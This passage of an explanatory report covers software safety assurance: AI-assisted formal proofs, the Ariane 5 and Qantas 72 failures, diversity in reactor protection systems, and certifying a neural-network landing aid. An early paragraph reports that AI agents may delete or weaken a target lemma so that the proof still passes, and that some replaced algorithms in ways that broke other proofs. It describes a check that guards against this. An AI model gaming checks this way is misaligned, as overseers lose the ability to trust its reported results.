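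Experts had already chosen the definitions and divided the theory into thousands of manageable lemmas, which gave the agent a large advantage. Other results cover more of the whole job. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a 7,800-line proof about a compiler took roughly 96 hours with an AI agent, whereas a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97 per cent of the 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another and proved the translations correct. The company estimates that the task would have taken people more than two and a half years. In a talk published by Lean (2026), Son Ho of Microsoft's cryptography library SymCrypt said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

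Agents have more trouble when they must write the program as well as the proof. *Vero* (2026) tests this on 43 software repositories with 2,705 specifications between them. On the harder ones, agents rewrote code in ways that broke existing proofs or stopped other parts of the repository from building. They also replaced difficult algorithms with simpler ones that met the same specification. This could be dangerous in a flight computer, because a simpler algorithm may be too slow, and the proof will not rule this out unless the specification includes a time limit.

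An agent can also satisfy the kernel by proving the wrong thing. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent free to edit the file may delete or weaken the target lemma, and the file will still pass. Their system therefore checks that the lemma is still present and unchanged, and blocks edits that assume the result instead of proving it. An assessor needs the same check. The AI should not need qualification as a tool, since the kernel verifies everything it writes. The kernel does need qualification, and a person has to read the theorem and confirm that it expresses the requirement.

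de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, expects the effort to move from writing proofs to defining what "correct" means. For aircraft software the saving will be smaller than the figures above suggest, because developers will still have to write and review requirements, trace them and test on the real computer. The likeliest early benefit is in later changes, where an agent can repair a proof overnight that an engineer would have spent weeks on.

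A proof about a program also depends on whatever the program runs on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run.

### Ariane 5: correct code for a different rocket

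On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded less than a minute into its flight. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. Both systems had the same hardware and software, and the software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the instruments before launch and had no use after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. During those seconds the program converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much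 faster than Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The error stopped the backup unit and, within a fraction of a second, the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that the air forces tore off the boosters.

The engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal velocity on Ariane 5, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

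An analyser such as Astrée would have raised an alarm at this conversion if the engineers had given it Ariane 5's range of velocities, but it could have proved the conversion safe if they had given it Ariane 4's. In a change-impact analysis that treated the new rocket as a change, the engineers would have had to ask which range to use.

The supplier had followed its specification even in the final failure, because the specification required the processor to shut down after any software exception. That is reasonable for a random hardware failure, where a healthy backup takes over, but here the fault was in the design, so the rule disabled two healthy units. Having separate teams write the two programs would not necessarily have helped, because different versions cannot correct a wrong requirement (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023, *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*).

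Tests and reviews had already led to thousands of corrections in the programme, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). But the full flight simulations used software in place of the real inertial units. The board concluded that feeding a real unit with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran that test, mainly because the trajectory was not in the specification the testers worked from.

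### Qantas flight 72: an input nobody had imagined

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia suddenly pitched nose-down. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The pilots diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

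*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, traced the command to the way the flight control computers handled angle-of-attack data. Three units each supplied a value. The computers normally compared all three and used the average of the first two. If either of those two jumped away from the others, the computers instead used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single false spike and with most patterns of several. But if one unit produced spikes 1.2 seconds apart, the second could get through as the remembered value expired.

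That day, one unit was sending false spikes and marking them as valid. It was probably sending a different measurement labelled as the angle of attack. Investigators never found what triggered the fault. They knew of only three cases in 128 million hours of operation, and the unit's self-tests could not detect it.

Peer reviews, a system safety assessment, tests and simulations in 1991 and 1992 had missed the weakness in the algorithm. Checking the code against the algorithm could not have found it, because the algorithm was at fault. The ATSB concluded that the manufacturer had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit might do. The accident was still consistent with Airbus having met its numerical target. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, for which the limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and one occurrence in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

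Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that it "is not affected by incorrect data from any one" of the three units (ATSB safety issue record, 2011). A model checker can test such a requirement against every possible sequence of readings, provided that the engineers let the faulty unit in the model send any value at any moment, not only values that fit the kinds of failure they have already seen.

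## Preventing one design fault from defeating every channel: reactor shutdown systems

Redundant computers running the same program all contain its design faults. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and used the manual brakes to stop the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without such an event. When one shared cause disables several redundant channels, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Nuclear regulators have worried about such failures since the 1960s, and they have gone further than aviation authorities in asking for a backup of a different design.

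### Four channels and a vote

A reactor shutdown system has a safe state that a flying aircraft lacks. In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop if two of the four channels trip or if the magnets lose power. Designers can therefore make most hardware failures cause an unnecessary shutdown instead of preventing a necessary one. Emergency cooling is harder to make fail-safe, because the fuel still gives off heat after the rods drop, and the pumps need power and a command to start.

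The protection system must also be separate from the ordinary control system. Suppose the control system takes its pressure reading from a sensor in one of the four protection channels, and the sensor sticks at a low value. The control system then raises the pressure, and that channel cannot detect the rise, so a single failure has both caused a disturbance and disabled one of the four channels that protect against it. American rules, which the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) reprints, restrict connections between the two systems for this reason. They also require two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction that work on different principles, one of which must use rods.

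Suppose that each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance, p, of failing to trip when it should. A two-out-of-four vote misses a shutdown only if at least three channels fail. If they fail independently, the chance of that is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

Suppose that 1 per cent of channel failures have a cause that affects all four. The chance of a missed shutdown is then at least 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵, which is 2,500 times as high as before. The table compares this vote with two others, assuming that each channel also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tripping when it should not.

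| Trips needed, out of four | Missed shutdown, independent failures | Missed shutdown, 1% shared | Needless shutdown, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Two | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The choice of voting rule greatly affects the chance of a missed shutdown if channel failures are independent, but makes almost no difference if 1 per cent of them are shared. Adding a fifth channel would not help either. Shared failures would be no more likely than independent ones to cause a missed shutdown only if they made up fewer than about four in a million of all channel failures.

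One per cent is also far too low for software. Four copies of a program that receive nearly the same readings normally fail together, so the shared fraction for a software fault is close to 100 per cent.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Different programs in different channels would solve the problem if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million new cases and compared the answers with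 those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases. But on 1,255 cases more than one program failed, and on two of those, eight failed. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson reported implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

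The programmers had often made different mistakes that had the same effect. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), an expert review for the NRC, reports that eight of the 27 programs mishandled the case of three radar points on a straight line. Several programmers had overlooked an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, one had chosen an inaccurate algorithm, one had a rounding problem, and one had apparently mistyped an array index. The difficulty of the case was enough to make these failures coincide. In another example from the review, users tried five commercial mathematics packages on the same integral. Separate teams in different countries had written the packages, but four of them gave −4/3 instead of the correct answer, 4/3.

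Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of using several versions, criticized the experiment along with some of his former students. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. They also said their own experiments had produced very few identical faults.

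In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on average in 0.07 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent in one of the UCLA experiments. The students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests. Their specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification included the algorithms and so made the programs more alike. The UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. A later NASA team, which included one of the critics, studied 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

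The critics objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if a majority of programs produce the same wrong answer, because a disagreement is at least visible. This objection deserves more weight for some systems than for others. A railway signal can turn red when its two programs disagree, a method used by Swedish railways. But a reactor trip program has a yes-or-no output, so if two programs out of three wrongly output "no shutdown", their answers are identical and the vote gives the wrong result.

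By Knight and Leveson's figures, a vote among three programs still cut the average failure probability from 7 in 10,000 to about 4 in 100,000, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have given a probability of about 1 in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the vote's failure probability by a factor of nearly 40.

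It is uncertain how far this applies to professional software. Ashmore and colleagues point out that the well-known experiments used students or hobby programmers. One of them, a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a website, found that using different languages made the programs more diverse, but that extra versions helped less as the individual programs became more reliable. This suggests that extra versions would help less in reactors, where each version should already be very reliable.

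Cost used to limit how often people wrote several versions of a program, since each version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models write programs cheaply. But programmers working 3,000 miles apart mishandled the same straight-line case, so ten programs from one language model may well share mistakes too.

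A more promising approach is functional diversity, in which each program measures something different. If a coolant pump stops, one program can trip the reactor on low flow and another on high temperature. They share neither sensors nor formulas, so a wrong threshold in one does not affect the other. Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues, in *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, describe how engineers at the reactor supplier AREVA estimated the probability that such programs fail together. They gave a simple trip function a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ per demand and assumed that identical copies would always fail together. For two functions with different inputs and formulas, they assumed that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 failures of one would also affect the other. The probability that both fail is therefore between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, rather than the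 10⁻¹⁰ that independence would give. Those fractions are expert judgements, as the engineers acknowledge, because there are hardly any data to estimate them from.

### Darlington: checking the code against tables

Canadian regulations required every power reactor to have two independent shutdown systems of different designs. At Darlington, a four-reactor station east of Toronto, one system drops rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the heavy water around the fuel. In the 1980s the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, put the trip decisions of both systems into software, more fully than any earlier Canadian station had. Separate teams wrote the two programs in different languages.

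The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, did not accept this diversity as a substitute for checking each program. It could not establish from prose requirements and ordinary tests that the programs were correct, and in the late 1980s it turned to the computer scientist David Parnas. He proposed writing the requirements as tables, a method he had helped to develop for the software of an American naval attack aircraft. An invented table for a pressure trip might look like this:

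| Measured pressure | Trip signal |
|---|---|
| Above 10.4 megapascals | On |
| From 10.2 to 10.4 megapascals | Same as before |
| Below 10.2 megapascals | Off |

The middle row stops the signal from flickering when the pressure hovers near the limit. Every possible reading must fall into exactly one row, so a reviewer can check mechanically for gaps and overlaps. In prose, an author can easily forget to say what happens between the two limits.

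One team wrote such tables from the requirements. Another team, working only from the code, wrote tables of what each piece of the program did. A third team had to show, step by step, that the two sets described the same function, and a fourth audited the work. If the programmer had written "10.4 or above" where the requirement said "above 10.4", the comparison would show that the tables differed at exactly 10.4 megapascals. A tester would find the mistake only by trying that exact value. The comparison amounted to a proof by hand, and tired people could make mistakes in it.

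The review delayed the first reactor's licence for months, while Ontario Hydro paid interest on a nearly finished station. Much of the delay arose because reviewers had to reconstruct the meaning of code that nobody had written with such a comparison in mind. The board allowed the reactor to start in 1989, but concluded that the programs were too hard to modify safely and required the company to replace them. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, then wrote a standard under which engineers produce the tables before the code. Replacing the programs took most of the 1990s.

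The tables could not show that 10.4 megapascals was the right limit. The two shutdown systems gave some protection against a wrong limit if they relied on different measurements. The National Research Council's review quotes the board's 1996 draft guide, which warned that two systems can lose their diversity when both use software for similar functions. The guide recommended different sensors, functions and timing to counter this.

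### Sizewell B: a computer system and a backup without one

Sizewell B in Suffolk is Britain's only pressurised-water reactor and began generating in 1995. The four channels of its primary protection system run the same software, about 100,000 lines supplied by the American company Westinghouse. The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, required Westinghouse to show that it had developed the software to a high standard. It also required people outside the development team to examine the finished product thoroughly.

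The outside examination included static analysis, which means studying a program without running it. Consultants translated the code into the notation of an analysis tool called MALPAS and compared what each procedure did to its variables with what the specification required. Static analysis of the source code would not reveal mistakes introduced by the compiler, so engineers also checked that the contents of the memory chips matched the source code. Another group fed simulated plant disturbances into the real equipment and compared its responses with those of a separate model. Such tests can support a modest reliability figure, but only if the simulated disturbances resemble real ones.

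Sizewell B also has a secondary protection system that uses no software. It is built from magnetic logic elements called Laddics and covers the faults that engineers expect more often than about once in a thousand years. Suppose one such fault occurs every ten years and the primary system fails on 1 demand in 1,000. On its own, the primary system would leave the fault unprotected about once in 10,000 years. If the secondary system independently fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the fault would go unprotected about once in ten million years. To achieve the same result alone, the primary system's software would have to be 1,000 times more reliable, and no feasible test could confirm that it was.

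The owner originally sought to claim 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for the primary system, but the final safety case needed only 10⁻³. The backup and the weaker claim made the case easier to believe, since a mistake in the static analysis or the tests would not by itself leave the reactor unprotected against common faults. A program and a set of magnetic circuits are also more likely to fail independently than two programs are. They could still fail together, because both systems depend on the same engineers' understanding of how the reactor behaves in an accident.

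### American policy from 1993 to 2024

In 1993 the NRC's staff proposed a policy on digital common-cause failure in a paper, SECY-93-087, and the agency's commissioners approved it with changes. Applicants had to show that the plant would cope with each accident in its safety report even if a common-cause failure disabled the digital system at the same moment. The commissioners considered this combination very unlikely, so they allowed realistic calculations instead of the pessimistic assumptions normally used in safety reports. If the failure would disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse way to perform that function or an equivalent one.

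Suppose the coolant pumps stop and none of the four digital channels responds. If the fuel would overheat in 30 seconds, the plant needs a second automatic trip of a different design. If operators would have 40 minutes to act, a manual switch that bypasses the computers may be enough. The backup does not have to meet the full standard for safety equipment, and it may itself be digital.

The policy did not specify how different the backup must be. Under 1996 guidelines, which the National Research Council reproduced in its review, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff could accept two systems that performed the same function if they came from different vendors. The Council was sceptical of this "nameplate" diversity because computers from different manufacturers often contain the same processor or operating system. The NRC later published a method for scoring diversity, but it warns in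 its 2024 guidance that nobody has benchmarked the method and that reviewers should not rely on it alone.

In NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), also known as SECY-22-0076, the staff proposed letting applicants use estimates of risk to argue that they need no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved this with edits on 25 May 2023, and NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) contains the new text. These are the main changes:

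| Subject | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the assessment | Every digital protection system | In proportion to the system's importance to risk |
| Method | Realistic analysis of each accident | Realistic analysis, a risk-informed approach, or both |
| Protection | A diverse means if the failure could disable a safety function | A diverse means only if the applicant cannot show that the failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated or unimportant to risk |
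| Control room | Independent displays and manual controls | The same, or another approach with a commensurate level of safety |

The commissioners relaxed the control-room requirement over the staff's objections. The staff had argued that if the displays and switches depended on the digital system, a common-cause failure that disabled it would also leave operators unable to shut down or cool the reactor by hand.

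Branch Technical Position 7-19, the guide NRC reviewers use, incorporated the new policy in May 2024. Applicants can now use several design features to help justify omitting a diverse backup. Segmentation divides functions among separate processors so that a failure in one does not spread. Predictable processing runs the same steps in the same order every cycle. Self-tests check for hidden failures, and access controls make the software harder to tamper with. The applicant has to justify whichever features it relies on, more rigorously where a failure would increase risk more.

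Applicants may not simply claim that a common-cause failure is improbable. The staff wrote in 2022 that there was too little experience to estimate reliably the probability of such failures in the most important systems, or how much a given design feature reduces that probability. They expect a bounding assessment, in which the analyst assumes a deliberately high probability of failure and calculates how much the failure would add to the frequency of core damage.

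Suppose that accidents in which only the new system could prevent core damage happen once in 10,000 years. If the analyst assumes that the software always fails, the added core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴ per year, which is far too high. If it is assumed to fail once in 1,000 demands, the added frequency is 10⁻⁷ per year, and the NRC's guidance treats anything below 10⁻⁶ as very small. The outcome therefore depends on whether 1 in 1,000 is a cautious assumption. Statistical testing of the kind used at Sizewell B could support that figure, but confidence in the vendor's development process alone could not.

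### The argument over diverse backups

The nuclear industry has long argued that regulators rely too much on diversity. In *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's American trade association, contends that a second system adds complexity, raises operating costs and diverts staff from work that matters more to safety, while leaving some causes of common failure unaddressed. The institute proposed replacing the traditional analysis with a safety case, in which engineers would look for unsafe commands that several channels could issue, trace their causes, and choose a protection for each in proportion to the risk.

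EPRI's *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), a report by the industry's research institute, argues that designers can remove triggers as well as faults, because a design fault does harm only when some condition triggers it. For example, a program that runs the same steps at a constant rate has no extra work to do during an accident, so an accident cannot make it fail from overload. Such measures usually add no complexity, whereas a diverse backup does, and the backup gives little protection if both systems follow the same wrong requirement.

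Operating experience offers some support. Enzinna and colleagues report that the processor modules in AREVA's protection system have run for 250 million hours without a common-cause software failure. If those hours were all independent, the failure rate would be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, with 95 per cent confidence. But redundant modules run side by side, so the calculation should count each group's hours only once. If the modules worked in groups of four, the limit would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

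Almost all of those hours were also uneventful. The engineers reply that their software executes the same instructions in normal operation and in an accident, so an accident puts no extra load on it. That argument is good for the operating system but weaker for the trip functions, because an accident produces readings that the program has never received before. A number that overflows only at an extreme pressure would overflow in all four channels at once. In a set of digital control systems that the engineers cite, about 36 per cent of failures came from maintenance and updates after installation, so a long record for an earlier version is only partly relevant.

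The NRC answers that complex digital systems have too many possible failure mechanisms for anyone to identify them all or test the systems fully. An analysis of known causes leaves out the unknown ones, which are the main reason for having a backup. The industry is right that a backup can be built to the same wrong requirement as the primary system, but that is a reason to give the backup a different function, as at Darlington, not to omit it. The added complexity is a real drawback. A backup can also act when it should not, so reviewers must examine false actuation as well as failure to act.

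Aviation authorities give less credit for diversity. DO-178B, an earlier edition of the aviation software standard, warned that the degree of protection from different software versions "is not usually measurable". Manufacturers therefore normally use different versions in addition to full verification, not to reduce it.

### Limerick and other digital upgrades

American reactor owners were slow to replace analogue protection systems. The Oconee plant in South Carolina was the first to install a full digital replacement, according to Enzinna and colleagues, but few followed. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) attributes the reluctance to the regulatory and financial risks that companies saw in being the first to use the NRC's newer, streamlined review process.

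Constellation, the owner of the two boiling-water reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania, took that risk. The NRC issued the licence amendment, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), on 2 January 2026, after an application in September 2022 and 30 supplementary letters. Announcing the approval, the NRC (2026) called Limerick the first operating plant it had authorised to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* puts the cost at 167 million dollars and reports that Constellation will install the equipment in phases, changing over the control rooms during refuelling outages.

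Common-cause failure matters more when several systems are merged. Separate equipment used to shut down the reactor and start the emergency cooling, so a fault in one did not necessarily affect the other, but a fault in the new system's shared software might affect both. Constellation's application included an analysis of how the plant would cope with such a failure. The redundant reactivity control system acts if the control rods fail to go in. The amendment also reclassifies this system as non-safety equipment and removes one of its automatic functions, which was to reduce the flow of feedwater. The policy permits non-safety equipment as a diverse backup if its quality is high enough. An assessor of a similar project should list every function that the merged system performs, assume that all of them fail together, and find out which remaining equipment could do each job in time.

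Even with approval, Constellation must finish testing and analysing critical components for earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference before Unit 1 restarts from the outage in which it installs the system. Limerick is weak evidence of how the 2023 policy will work, because Constellation applied under the old one. The policy will get a harder test when an applicant asks to protect a reactor with one digital system and no diverse automatic backup. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported in July that the NRC has proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, so the surrounding rules may change before then.

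## Applying the certification steps to a learned component

A manufacturer that wants to use a trained neural network in an aircraft has to follow the same certification steps as for any other equipment, but some of those steps no longer produce useful evidence. Daedalean, the Swiss company that studied learned components with EASA, built a landing aid that illustrates this. A camera on the nose of a small aircraft takes pictures of the view ahead in daylight and clear weather. A neural network finds the runway in each picture and locates its corners. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position, smooths the result over time, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

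| Step | For rule-based software | For the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Ranks each failure by its effect | Works as before |
| Tracing | Links each piece of code to a requirement | Stops at the network, where training data stand in for detailed requirements |
| Structural coverage | Exposes missing tests and code without a purpose | Nears 100 per cent after a few pictures and reveals little |
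| Testing | Checks chosen cases on each side of a limit | Works only if the test pictures represent the operating domain |
| Change control | Repeats the checks that a change affects | Retraining can affect every output |

### Hazard analysis and the error budget

Hazard analysis still works for a learned component because it starts from a function's effect on the aircraft, regardless of how the function was built. If the display goes blank, the pilot looks out of the window and lands. If it shows the runway 50 metres too far to the left, with no warning, the pilot may follow the false position. In a worked example based on this system, EASA assumes that failures could reach the "hazardous" severity category, and be more severe if the system were connected to an autopilot.

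A hazardous failure normally calls for level B, but EASA will at first accept learned components only up to level C, or level D if the training data have no labels. Developers also may not lower the level of a part inside the learned component, although ARP4754B allows this for conventional designs. They would therefore have to show that the failure is no worse than major, most likely by arguing that the pilot can see the real runway. Like Boeing's case for MCAS, that argument relies on an assumption about how quickly a pilot notices a fault, so an assessor should ask for simulator trials in which the display drifts slowly and plausibly.

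The network will make some mistakes, so engineers have to work out how many the system can tolerate. EASA's example measures detection by recall, the share of real runways that the network finds, and precision, the share of its reported runways that are real. Poor recall leaves the pilot without guidance, while poor precision gives false guidance, so these failures belong in different fault trees.

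The network can also find the right runway but misplace it slightly. Suppose the software judges distance from the apparent width of a 45-metre-wide runway, and each pixel covers a hundredth of a degree (an invented figure). A one-pixel error in the width then makes the distance estimate wrong by about 16 metres at 2 kilometres, and by about 97 metres at 5 kilometres. When the FAA studied the system with Daedalean, the engineers did a similar sensitivity analysis to find how errors in the network's output would affect the calculated position.

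The smoothing software removes some errors, since an aircraft cannot jump 100 metres sideways between two pictures. How much it helps depends on whether errors persist. Suppose that the network misplaces the runway in one picture in 100, and that a false position reaches the pilot only if five pictures in a row are wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that any given five pictures were all wrong would be 1 in 10 billion. But successive pictures look almost the same. If each error has a 90 per cent chance of recurring in the next picture, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 150. The engineers stated their accuracy requirements for sequences of pictures because accuracy on single pictures would have been a poor measure of the guidance the pilot receives.

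Unlike conventional software, a learned component has a measurable error rate that engineers can enter in a fault tree. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the industry's draft standard for machine learning, calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". But the errors are design faults, not random breakages. A second camera system with the same network would receive nearly the same picture and make the same mistake, so engineers could not multiply the two error rates to get the probability that both fail.

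### Training data in place of detailed requirements

Developers can trace the requirement to detect a runway only as far as the network. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the machine produces the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs. Developers instead write requirements for the data, and these requirements depend on the operating domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) treats this domain as a key part of the developer's argument for approval.

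EASA's example describes the operating domain with at least eight parameters. Six concern the flight: altitude, approach angle, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The other two, brightness and contrast, concern the camera. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For example, an aircraft 5 kilometres from the runway should not be at a height of 20 metres.

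The developers must then show that the data are complete, meaning that they cover the whole domain. One method divides each parameter into bands and counts the pictures in each combination. Eight parameters with five bands each give 390,625 combinations, so ten pictures of each would require nearly 4 million. EASA asks for performance results covering every pair of parameters, which here means only 700 combinations. Covering every pair is practical, but it can miss problems that occur only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet runway and a long distance.

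The data must also be representative, meaning that each condition appears about as often as it will in service. A collection with as many pictures of snow as of dry tarmac may be complete, but the average error measured on it will differ from the average error in service. An assessor should ask for both the overall error rate and the rate in each part of the domain, for the same reason that automatic landing has separate limits for average and worst conditions.

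Counting combinations of the listed parameters cannot show whether a parameter is missing from the list. EASA acknowledges that it is impossible to codify every background that might appear in a picture. A motorway beside the airport or fresh paint on a closed runway may cause the network to make errors even when all eight parameters are within their ranges. According to EASA, judging whether the list is complete usually takes extensive expert work and has to be done case by case.

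Labels are part of the requirements too. For the runway system, several people working independently marked the four corners of the runway in every picture, and reviewers checked samples and compared them with other data. These checks catch careless mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that everyone shares. On some runways, aircraft must land beyond a displaced threshold, which lies past the start of the tarmac. If the labelling instructions said to mark the start of the tarmac, the network would learn to guide pilots to the wrong point. It would still pass every test, because the test pictures would have the same error. Only validation of the labelling instructions can find such a fault.

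### Coverage and testing

A typical node in a network adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The program repeats this instruction for every node and every picture, so processing one picture runs nearly every line of code. Testers could also require pictures that make each node's total positive at least once and negative at least once, which may not take many pictures. But a network with 1,000 such nodes has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative totals, and its behaviour depends on the combination, so testing each node both ways is very weak evidence of how the network will behave.

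Structural coverage is also supposed to expose unintended functions. A network might recognise runways partly by the car parks next to them, but coverage would not expose this because no line of code refers to car parks. The study with the FAA used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Such a map might reveal the reliance on car parks, but only in the pictures that someone examines. Structural coverage is still just as useful for the conventional code that prepares the pictures and smooths the results.

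Testing therefore has to provide most of the evidence. Developers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set for the final measurement. The test set loses its value if developers keep adjusting the network until it passes. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report of the second project between EASA and Daedalean, warns that repeated use of the test set needs careful control. In EASA's example, separate groups create the training and test data, and the developers have no access to the test set.

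Splitting the pictures at random would not be enough, because two pictures from the same approach are almost identical. Daedalean took account of runways and landings when dividing its data, so that it could test the network on runways absent from the training data. Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*, which carries the company's announcement, reports that in flight tests the system detected one such runway from almost 5 kilometres away. The result is encouraging but covers only one runway. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on fewer than 1 in 100 new runways, testers would need to try it on about 300 of them without a failure, however many pictures they took of each.

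EASA also asks developers to put a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rate measured in development and the true rate in service. One classical result from learning theory limits it to

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training pictures and δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures flexibility as the largest number of pictures that networks of the chosen design could label in every possible way. If d is a million and there are 10 million training pictures, the formula allows the true error rate to be 55 percentage points above the measured one, so the limit is useless. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 billion pictures. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large networks.

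A limit based on the test set does not depend on d. With 10,000 independent test pictures, a standard inequality gives 99 per cent confidence that the true error rate is no more than 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. That is precise enough to compare two networks, but far too loose to establish a limit of 10⁻⁷. Both results also assume that pictures in service come from the same distribution as those in development. Ladkin and Littlewood found this condition very hard to meet for software that suppliers called proven in use.

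Developers must also test the network with sensor noise, with inputs at the edges of its domain and outside it, and with pictures altered to cause errors. Mathematical proofs can replace some of these tests, but EASA considers the proofs limited so far to small regions around particular inputs.

### The W-shaped process

EASA calls the whole programme of work "learning assurance". It extends development assurance to the learning process. Developers must also show that the component handles inputs it was not trained on.

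Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the other side, testing larger and larger parts. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W because developers have to verify a network twice. On the first descent, developers write the requirements, prepare the data, choose the network's design and the measures of success, and train the network. On the first climb, they evaluate it on the test set. On the second descent, they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and on the second climb, they verify it there. Near the end, an independent check confirms that they used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

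The second verification is necessary because conversion can change the network. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and then round the weights to fewer bits to save memory and time. A rounding error that shifts the detected corner of a runway by one pixel matters more at 5 kilometres than at 2. If the conversion affects performance, EASA wants the developers to return to the learning stage and verify the network again. The choice of processor can also cause problems, because existing guidance covers conventional processors but not graphics processors, where many calculations compete for the same resources and timing can vary.

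Most of these tasks resemble good practice in conventional development, with records, independent reviews and version control extended to the data. The process makes data-handling mistakes less likely and gives an assessor something to inspect. It does not show how closely performance on the test set matches performance in service, so an assessor still has to judge the operating domain and the test data directly.

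### What retraining does to an approval

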